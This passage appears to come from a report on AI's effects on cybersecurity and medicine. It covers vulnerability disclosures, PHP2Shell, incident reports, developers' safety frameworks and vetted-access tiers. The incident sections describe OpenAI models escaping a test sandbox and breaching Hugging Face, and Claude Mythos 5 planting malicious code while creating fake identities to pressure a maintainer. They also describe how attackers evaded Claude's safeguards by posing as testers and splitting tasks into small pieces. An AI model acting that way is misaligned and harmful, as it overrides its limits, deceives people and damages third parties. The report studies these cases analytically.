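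Across all software, the share of flaws exploited soon after publication has also fallen because more flaws are being published. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with earlier years, while the number of published flaws grew by 45% from the previous six months. Zero-days also fell from 28.9% of newly exploited flaws in 2025 to 23.4%. Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, 1.3% had been exploited, about the same rate as for all flaws.

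In another count, Google's threat researchers found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). They attribute the increase to attackers turning published flaws into working attacks more quickly, not to more zero-days. Extra disclosures create this danger for anyone slow to install patches. Neither count separates the Glasswing firms from the rest, so neither contradicts Mosk's result, but they give little reason to assume that attacks have declined.

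### How well the comparison holds up

Mosk repeated the analysis of disclosures in several ways. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Comparison | Disclosures multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, Chinese firms | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| Poisson model, Chinese firms | 3.1 | 1.8 to 5.5 |
| Main model, allowing for an earlier trend | 2.0 | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| Main model, separating out Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
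| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May only | 1.4 | 0.95 to 2.1 |
| Pretend launch a year earlier | 0.97 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

The pretend launch in April 2025 is a placebo test. Nothing had happened then, so finding an "effect" would have shown that the method was unreliable. It found none. Mosk also saw no statistically significant difference in trend in the months before access, but a small sample can hide a real difference. *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (2023) re-examined 49 studies with related designs and found that many lacked evidence for the parallel-trends assumption or had too little data once possible violations were taken into account. Over the longer period from January 2024, the Glasswing firms' disclosures were already growing about 2% a month faster than the Chinese firms'. Allowing for this reduces the estimate only from 2.2 to 2.0.

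Anthropic chose large firms with widely used software and big security teams as launch partners. A firm that was about to expand its search anyway would look like a success for the model. The placebo test cannot rule this out because it covers a different year. The partners also had free usage credits and a burst of publicity, so the estimate measures the combined effect of the model, the credits and the publicity.

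The Chinese firms also had no access to any other American frontier model. When Mosk adjusted for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 2.2 to 1.6 in the main model, but only from 3.1 to 2.8 in the Poisson model. The adjustment may remove too much of the effect, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March. But it doesn't cover later models such as GPT-5.5, which came out in April.

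The 26 large non-Chinese firms could use those public models, so they are the best check on this problem. The estimate against them is 1.4, and its interval just includes no effect, though it is statistically significant in another test that relies only on the variation among the Glasswing firms. Most of the drop from 2.2 seems to come from the shorter period, since the effect measured against the Chinese firms was also small in the first two months. About 50 organisations had access at the start, but Mosk counts only the twelve named partners, so some of the 26 may have had it too, which would make the estimate too low.

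Very few Chinese firms disclose many flaws. The average firm discloses 0.6 a month, and five companies, mostly makers of routers and other network equipment, account for about two-thirds of the total. Limiting the group to the 27 best-known Chinese technology companies reduces the increase from about 120% to about 90%. Those companies still average only five flaws a month, so they are a weak basis for predicting what Microsoft would have done.

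With only 13 firms on the other side, a single firm could also distort the result. Mosk left out each one in turn, and the ratio stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. Eleven of the twelve methods used to calculate the statistical uncertainty exclude a zero effect. The twelfth gives an interval that includes zero, even though Mosk reports a p-value of 0.0000 for the same method. The interval and the p-value are hard to reconcile, but the other results are consistent enough that the discrepancy matters little.

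Chinese law requires companies to report flaws to the government within two days and forbids researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. The method still works despite such differences as long as they don't change around the launch. Mosk found no new rules, no fall in the number of flaws that Chinese companies published themselves, and more independent researchers credited on Chinese flaws than before. But VulDB, which issues many of the CVE numbers for Chinese products, issued far fewer from May to July, which probably inflated the estimates for those months. Public data also omit any flaws that the Chinese government kept secret.

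Given these checks, the increase in disclosures is very likely real, but its size and how much of it came from Mythos Preview alone remain uncertain. The checks also cannot show whether users were safer, because Mosk has no data on whether people installed the patches, and many organisations take months to do so.

### The rise at other large companies

*Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a similar increase with a simpler method. It counted flaws of high or critical severity published by 21 large technology organisations and found about 1,500 in June, more than three and a half times the earlier monthly record. An update (Epoch AI, 2026) put June at around 1,550 and July at around 2,500, about five times the record. Severity ratings change over time, and by the update the record itself had risen from roughly 440 to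 490.

Both studies use the CVE catalogue and many of the same companies, so Epoch AI's count is not independent confirmation. The count also has no comparison group, and Epoch AI acknowledges that greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the rise.

Several of the 21 organisations, including Oracle and Adobe, were not launch partners. In Mosk's data, Oracle's count rose from 28 flaws a month before the launch to 67 in April and May, then to 719 a month from June to September. Adobe's count more than doubled. These firms may have received Mythos Preview in the June expansion or used other models. The steepest rise at the Glasswing firms came in the same months, after Epoch AI had reported the release of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. The later disclosures are therefore poor evidence about the value of getting one model two months early.

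Four days after Mosk's paper, VulnCheck published a much less impressive count, without discussing Mosk's. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers had exploited two of the 442. A flaw that Microsoft finds in Windows with Anthropic's model usually carries no credit to Anthropic, so it appears in Mosk's count but not in VulnCheck's.

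### Unequal protection between countries

Mosk concludes that restricted access created an "asymmetry in software security" between firms in different countries. American firms with the model found and repaired many more hidden flaws, while Chinese and Russian firms could not use it. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, except that a private company set it. If developers continue to release their best models first to selected firms, a country's software security will depend partly on whether its firms are among them.

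The gap may be short-lived. Mosk cites a British government finding that the best Chinese models are as good at cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, according to most assessments, China will probably have models comparable to the new American ones within about a year, if it doesn't already. But a defender who catches up after a year will have left flaws open in the meantime, and attackers may get the better models too.

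The study shows inequality in the number of flaws disclosed, but not yet in harm to users. It provides no evidence that attackers exploited more Chinese software because its makers lacked the model. A company's nationality is also a poor guide to where its users live. A Windows patch protects people in China who install it, and an unpatched flaw in a Chinese router endangers its owners in Europe or America. Criminals already link large numbers of such routers into networks for attacks, so withholding the model from the router's maker can also make people in other countries less safe.

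## Incident reports

In an incident report, a victim, developer or investigator describes one attack or failure. Researchers depend on these reports to learn how an attack unfolded and what part AI played in it, which they cannot learn from Mosk's count of the flaws that attackers exploited. A single verified case proves that something can happen, and a detailed report can show which safeguard failed.

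Incident reports cannot show how common a problem is, because many cases go unnoticed or unpublished. If the published total rises from 10 one year to 30 the next, incidents may have tripled, or companies may have become three times as good at noticing them.

### PHP2Shell, from discovery to patch

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both. In one, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could leave half-prepared data behind, which PHP later treated as valid. In the other, an error could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier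 request.

A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory-limit flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. Nobody could find a way to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many third-party add-ons. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this "a structural failure".

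AI-assisted audits made fixing the flaw urgent. The Foundation had PHP scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, but says later reports showed the full danger. The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July under an OpenAI programme for open-source software and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported another method of attack on 24 August. The models' share of this work is unclear. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits "a new group of security researchers and a fresh sprinkling of AI".

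The reports came close enough together to suggest that attackers with similar tools could soon have found the attack too. PHP's developers had known of the problem for about two years, but the main obstacles to fixing it were a lack of proof that it was dangerous and too few people to repair it. After 11 August they had the proof and the people, and they released the patches 71 days later. The team was also sorting through other AI-assisted reports. Between July and mid-October it published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

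### The leak and the first attacks

The developers had planned to publish on 22 October. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Calif deleted it, but copies spread and helped others develop exploits. Early the next morning, the software company Chainguard, which had received the patch in advance, released software containing it. Attackers could now study the fix while nearly everyone else was still waiting for it. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day.

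Attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded attempts to exploit them since 17 October, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). Either the details had already got out or somebody had found the flaws independently.

The patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and an analysis that Greig cites found at least 758,000 internet addresses running versions that no longer receive updates. Security researchers at Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Banks in Japan also went offline, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

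Attackers made millions of attempts in the first days, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites experts who said that most of the published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, by 30 October, attackers had not compromised any site running WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites in PHP.

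*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by the security company GreyNoise, gives the most precise count. The company's decoy servers recorded 209,276 attempts between 21 and 28 October, of which two succeeded, or about one in 100,000. Both came from the same address. This rate describes crude, automated attacks, because a skilled attacker would rather use a rare exploit on a chosen target than on random servers.

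By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The quick patches and shutdowns were worth the disruption if they prevented break-ins, but if the attack was too difficult for most people, many sites went offline for little benefit. GreyNoise's result favours the second explanation for the first week, since attackers almost always failed even though at least some of its decoys were deliberately vulnerable. But nobody knew that on 21 October, and exploits usually become more reliable with time.

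The repairs were also incomplete. Two days after the patches came out, somebody published a related flaw that also let outsiders run commands. PHP's developers did not announce a fix for it until mid-November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026).

### Attackers who used AI

One group used PHP2Shell to break into real networks, apparently with help from AI. On 25 October, four days after the patches, the group took full control of 25 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. A firewall filters the traffic entering a network, so an attacker who controls one is well placed to reach everything behind it. Researchers at the Israeli security company Dream recovered some of the attackers' files and suspect a link to China (The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network*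 (2026)).

The attackers began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls whose control pages were open to the internet. About 5,000 responded with their version number, and 240 of those were in the chosen countries and ran a suitable version. The attack worked on roughly one in ten of these. This success rate was far higher than the one GreyNoise recorded because the attackers had built their exploit for this one product. They then extracted login details from a network affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News reports three compromised systems there, while *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reports two.

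Dream did not name the firewalls' manufacturer, but Arghire identified it as Palo Alto Networks. The firewalls ran PHP 8.0, which is too old for the official patches, so their owners had to wait for a fix from the manufacturer. To gain full control, the attackers also needed a second flaw, Fragnesia, which is in the Linux kernel and had been public since May. Palo Alto Networks did not fix it in the firewalls until November, according to Arghire (2026) in *Palo Alto Networks Patches Fragnesia Flaw Used to Root Firewalls*, even though the company was a launch partner in Project Glasswing.

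The evidence of AI use is indirect. The attackers had installed Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and an attack tool connected to models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi. Nearly 40 of their scripts had the consistent structure and comments typical of AI-written code. They probably used AI to write software, but the evidence does not show which model wrote what, what mistakes the models made or whether the attackers could have managed without them.

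Anthropic had much better evidence about the espionage campaign it reported in November 2025, because the attackers were using Claude and the company could read their instructions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

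The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by posing as a security company testing its clients' defences and by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it obtained. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from exploration to attack and the choice of what to steal.

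Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of the report. This is a share of the work, so it is a poor measure of how much the human part mattered. An attack can involve thousands of routine steps and still depend on a few good decisions. People also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though this was a 2025 model and newer ones are much more capable.

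Outsiders could not check most of this because Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces that other security companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it can catch people who misuse them. But the report embarrassed the company, so Anthropic probably did not invent the case.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

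In other cases, models went beyond their task without an attacker's involvement. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems and suspected an autonomous AI agent. It learned only the following week that the agent belonged to OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In an internal test of cyber skill, OpenAI asked two of its most capable models to look for possible routes of attack. The test was supposed to run in an isolated environment. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests for the test, so that refusals would not hide how well they could attack. The models broke out of the environment and breached Hugging Face. The breach exposed internal datasets and users' login details, according to ITPro.

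OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* followed in August. OpenAI's agents had also entered other organisations' systems, and the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). OpenAI concluded that the safeguards around its public products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. It promised tighter network controls in its research systems, closer monitoring of models' written reasoning and a more centralised response to incidents.

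The conclusion about safeguards is plausible, but it comes from the company responsible and concerns something that did not happen. The missed warnings are more informative because they show that better detection alone would not have solved the problem. OpenAI had signs that its models were getting out of their test environments but failed to act on them.

OpenAI also argued that models this capable could help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation but drew a different lesson. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes him calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". The breach partly supports both positions. The models found weaknesses that Hugging Face's own staff had not, but Hugging Face had no say in the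 test.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

A few days later, AISI discovered that models in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. It had run the same security challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of those runs, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

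In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). AISI had given the models internet access and switched off their filters against cyber misuse (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). Neither company sells its model in that form. AISI found no resulting harm.

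Models acted improperly in ten of the 122 runs, or 8%, but the rate differed greatly between models. If AISI divided the runs evenly, Mythos 5 had about 17 and must have acted improperly in eight or nine of them, or about half. That rate would cover only one challenge under unusually permissive conditions, so a company could not use it to estimate how often the model would do the same in ordinary work.

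In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario to test whether Mythos 5 had taken the real project for part of the exercise. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, so confusion about the target does not explain the behaviour. Neither does ignorance that it was wrong, because the model often said such an attack would be harmful when AISI asked it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain their better behaviour. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct in the incident "a severe form of dishonesty".

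Confusion is a more likely explanation for four earlier incidents involving Claude. An outside company had built cyber tests for Anthropic and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error gave Claude real internet access, and it attacked real systems. The usual cyber safeguards were off here too. Anthropic then searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no others as serious. But a Claude model reviewing a transcript might overlook the same things that another Claude model overlooked while acting.

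### Running such models on a defender's network

All these incidents happened in tests with safeguards reduced or removed, so they are poor evidence about an ordinary chatbot but much better evidence about cyber defence. Safeguards often block a model from finding flaws and proving them with exploits, so a defender who needs this work done may use a version with fewer safeguards. The defender may also give the model login details, access to internal systems and hours of unsupervised time. These conditions are closer to the tests than to everyday use.

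A security team's own tool could therefore cause a breach. The model might gain access to a supplier's system connected to the network, or change a program it was only supposed to examine. If the system belongs to someone else, the company may have to explain the break-in to the owner and perhaps to the police.

Instructions are weak protection. In the four Claude incidents, the model's instructions were wrong about where it was, and in AISI's replays, accurate information made no difference. A defender needs barriers that hold whatever the model does, such as a network with no physical connection to the internet and login details that expire after the task. Someone also has to watch the model's outgoing connections and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI had the technical skill to set this up, but its test environment still failed, so a hospital or a small water company should not assume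 it will do better.

### Errors and harm in medicine

Reports of medical harm are fewer and harder to interpret. The most systematic source is the US record of device recalls. A recall there often means that the manufacturer corrects the software while the device stays in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

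These numbers don't measure the rate of harm. A recall shows that a manufacturer or regulator found a fault, and many faults injure nobody. Manufacturers who monitor their products closely will also find more to recall. If nobody checks a program, it could have no recalls even if, for example, it misses more cancers when reading mammograms from an unfamiliar scanner.

In injury reports, the harm is known but the cause is uncertain. Reuters investigated a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts*, 2026). After the manufacturer added AI to it in 2021, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions or injuries, compared with fewer than ten before. At least ten patients were injured, some seriously. But anyone can file such a report, the FDA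 does not confirm the cause, and more surgeons may have been using the system. The system's current owner told Reuters there was no credible evidence that the AI had caused any injury.

Recall records also leave out general-purpose chatbots, which developers do not usually sell as medical devices. The American patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked misuse of chatbots as the greatest health technology hazard for 2026. In one of its tests, a chatbot approved a position for a surgical electrode that could have burned the patient in a real operation.

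*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented injury involving a chatbot. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, which is poisonous in large amounts, and used it for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, then began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks there before recovering.

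Even in this case, the doctors could not establish exactly what advice the man had received from the chatbot, because they never saw the conversation. When they asked an older version, ChatGPT 3.5, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer included a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may have read advice about cleaning products and applied it to food. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can contribute to a poisoning, but it does not show how often this happens.

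Medical failures are harder to detect than cyber failures, partly because they leave fewer traces. Hugging Face could examine its records, find the intruder and eventually learn whose it was. Patients rarely bring their chatbot conversations to hospital, and a clinic may not record whether a doctor looked at the software's score before deciding. If the doctor accepted a wrong suggestion through automation bias, the patient's file will contain only the doctor's decision.

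Harm from screening software is also harder to recognise than a break-in. Login details don't end up on a stranger's server unless something has gone wrong, but people develop cancer after a clear screening result whether or not software was involved. In the MASAI trial's AI arm, some women with interval cancers may have had a tumour that two radiologists would have caught, while other women may have avoided an interval cancer because the software helped find their tumour. No doctor could tell from one woman's file whether double reading would have helped her, so ordinary incident reporting would probably miss the harm.

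## Developers' safety frameworks and access rules

Developers can reduce harm before any incident by deciding which dangers should hold back a model and who may use it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework for the first decision. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks set thresholds for cyber capability, but Anthropic's current one does not, and none of the three sets a threshold for medical error. Access rules affect most security teams more directly, because Anthropic and OpenAI now offer their strongest cyber capabilities only to customers they have vetted.

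### Thresholds for cyber capability

A threshold in a safety framework is a level of capability at which the developer promises extra precautions. OpenAI has two for cyber, called High and Critical. OpenAI rates a model High if it can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or if it can give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Hugging Face breach showed why safeguards matter before release, because OpenAI's models did the damage during an internal test.

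In August 2026, GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, reached the High level but not Critical, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A few days earlier in the same month, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

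Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold. A model crosses it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. When a model's test results reach an alert level set below the threshold, staff assess how close the model is to the threshold and plan a response. If the model crosses the threshold, they must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model can go to outside customers only after an internal governance body accepts the risk. Google DeepMind also recommends stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards.

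Google DeepMind does not define "severe scale" with a figure, and it judges for itself whether a model has reached it. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Similarly, a group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends that company's safeguards.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. It has no cyber threshold. In February, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still listed one for Anthropic, covering models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic rewrote its policy eleven days later.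 The company must now publish regular risk reports on at least the four dangers listed above, but covering cyber attacks is optional.

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April even though its framework had no cyber threshold that required it to. This suggests that the company will act on dangers that its framework doesn't cover. But without such a threshold, outsiders have no published standard for judging when Anthropic should restrict the next model, or whether it has lifted a restriction too soon.

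The Frontier Model Forum found that most developers' thresholds concern two dangers: models that let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that attack without human help. The frameworks generally do not set thresholds for models helping highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm.

### How much defensive benefit counts

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers must weigh the benefits to defenders when they decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold and which safeguards it needs. The three frameworks do this in different ways.

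Google DeepMind cites cyber defence as a reason not to tighten security for model weights further. A state might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but the company argues that automated cyber defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, so still tighter security is probably not justified. Its factors for deciding on a release include the size of the release, since a small private one may carry much less risk, and what other public models can already do, but they do not expressly include benefits to defenders.

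Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its policy does not set out how to compare them, and the requirement covers benefits of every kind. The benefits to cyber defence clearly shape OpenAI's access rules. The company acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misuse and from their own behaviour, but considers the risk worth taking to speed up cyber defence.

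According to the Forum's summary, a model crosses one of Meta's thresholds if it can find and reliably exploit critical flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. This is close to what people want to prevent, but it is very hard to test before release because the result depends on how quickly thousands of maintainers work as well as on the model.

### Where medical error fits in

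OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has four categories of severe risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google DeepMind's categories are similar. Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Harm from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or misses cancers on mammograms fits none of these categories.

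Anthropic leaves other risks to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and Google DeepMind leaves them to Google's general safety practices. Usage policies mostly put the responsibility on the customer. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required businesses offering medical guidance to the public to have a qualified professional review the guidance and to disclose the use of AI. OpenAI's policy barred tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Google's terms for developers using Gemini prohibited its use in clinical practice.

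Developers also test their models on medical tasks. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in 2025, scores answers in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 physicians. Such tests help buyers judge a model, but no result on them would trigger a delay under any of the three frameworks.

The frameworks focus on disasters, while medical errors usually harm people one at a time, though the total can still be large. If 100 million people asked a chatbot about their health each week and its advice seriously harmed one in a million of them, about 5,200 people would be hurt each year, but no single event would count as a disaster under the frameworks.

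### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were identical apart from the limits on Fable, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

Anyone with a suitable paid plan can use Fable. Its safeguards check each request, and if they flag one as risky, a less capable model answers instead. For most Claude applications, the substitute is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Mythos is for vetted users, who can get answers from the stronger model on these subjects. This lets Anthropic sell the same model to the public for ordinary programming and to security teams for work that involves attacks.

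Harmful requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model with Mythos-level cyber skill to everyone. Later that month it launched Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class that it had "made safe for general use". Sending many requests to a weaker model makes such a release safer, but some of those requests will be harmless. Anthropic later changed Fable 5's biology safeguards because they had flagged too many harmless requests.

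On one test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score very little. These scores average many kinds of task, and the safeguards would probably hinder a virologist much more than a physicist.

### Why biomedical researchers need permission

Biology has the same dual-use problem as cybersecurity. Researchers may need to know how a virus enters human cells so that they can block it or use a disabled virus to carry a treatment. Someone else could use the same knowledge to make a virus more dangerous. A model that designs proteins to bind to a chosen target could help develop a cancer drug or, with a different target, a toxin.

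Anthropic's first biological threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The second covers models that could replace one of the few world-class specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Here, Anthropic is concerned about an event at least as bad as COVID-19. At both levels, Anthropic plans filters that are hard to trick, with exemptions for trusted users. Researchers whose legitimate work triggers the filters can apply for an exemption through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

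Damage from a biological attack would probably be harder to repair than damage from a cyber attack. Google DeepMind notes that defences against some biological weapons are difficult to build, but expects automated defence to help against cyber attacks. A new vaccine takes far longer to test, make and distribute than a software patch, which a company can send to millions of computers in a day.

These rules should have little effect on cancer screening, because reading a mammogram does not require knowing how to alter a virus. They are more likely to affect laboratory research into how cancers start and how to treat them. The 2023 promise of "early cancer detection and prevention" covers some of that research, so the medical half of the promise also has dual-use problems.

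### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the combined programme's three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
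| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An application goes through these steps:

1. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and every applicant describes the intended work.
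2. Organisations attest to their security. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor login and replace the keys that connect their software to Claude at least every seven days. The higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and controls on outgoing network connections.
3. Applicants for Red Team Access provide evidence of their work. A testing firm can show an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A company's own team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.
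4. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government. The applicant has to show which authorised work the Red Team tier would prevent.
5. After approval, Anthropic relaxes the safeguards to suit the tier. In larger organisations, an administrator must then choose which staff get access.
6. Anthropic stores the users' conversations so that it can look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at any time. Some organisations with an existing exemption can use the models internally without this storage.

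All tiers prohibit extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that overload a service. Organisations need separate approval to use the models for their own customers. For example, a security firm may deliver finished work that its staff have reviewed, but it cannot yet offer a product that lets customers instruct the model directly.

Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic tested the access tiers on simulated multi-stage attacks. The safeguards stopped the generally available model at the first prompt every time. They stopped 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access. Under Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of the 50 attempts, the same number as with no safeguards.

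Defense Access is therefore still a heavily restricted product. The test included only 50 attempts, so the share of attacks that get past its safeguards could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. An attacker could also try repeatedly, which monitoring is meant to catch. At 8% per attempt, ten independent attempts would give a 57% chance of getting past the safeguards at least once, though not necessarily of completing an attack. The test did not measure how often Defense Access blocks work it should allow, and Anthropic warns approved users that this will sometimes happen.

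### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and gives them general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work, including finding unknown flaws and writing exploits.

The tiers differ most clearly in OpenAI's own test of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual filters and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, where those filters are removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, in Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference because OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse these requests, so it had to train a different version to complete them.

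GPT-5.6-Cyber refused less often than Sol but was not always more skilled. It was better at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, and at judging the severity of new flaws. It did worse on a test that included writing a report for maintainers, partly because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

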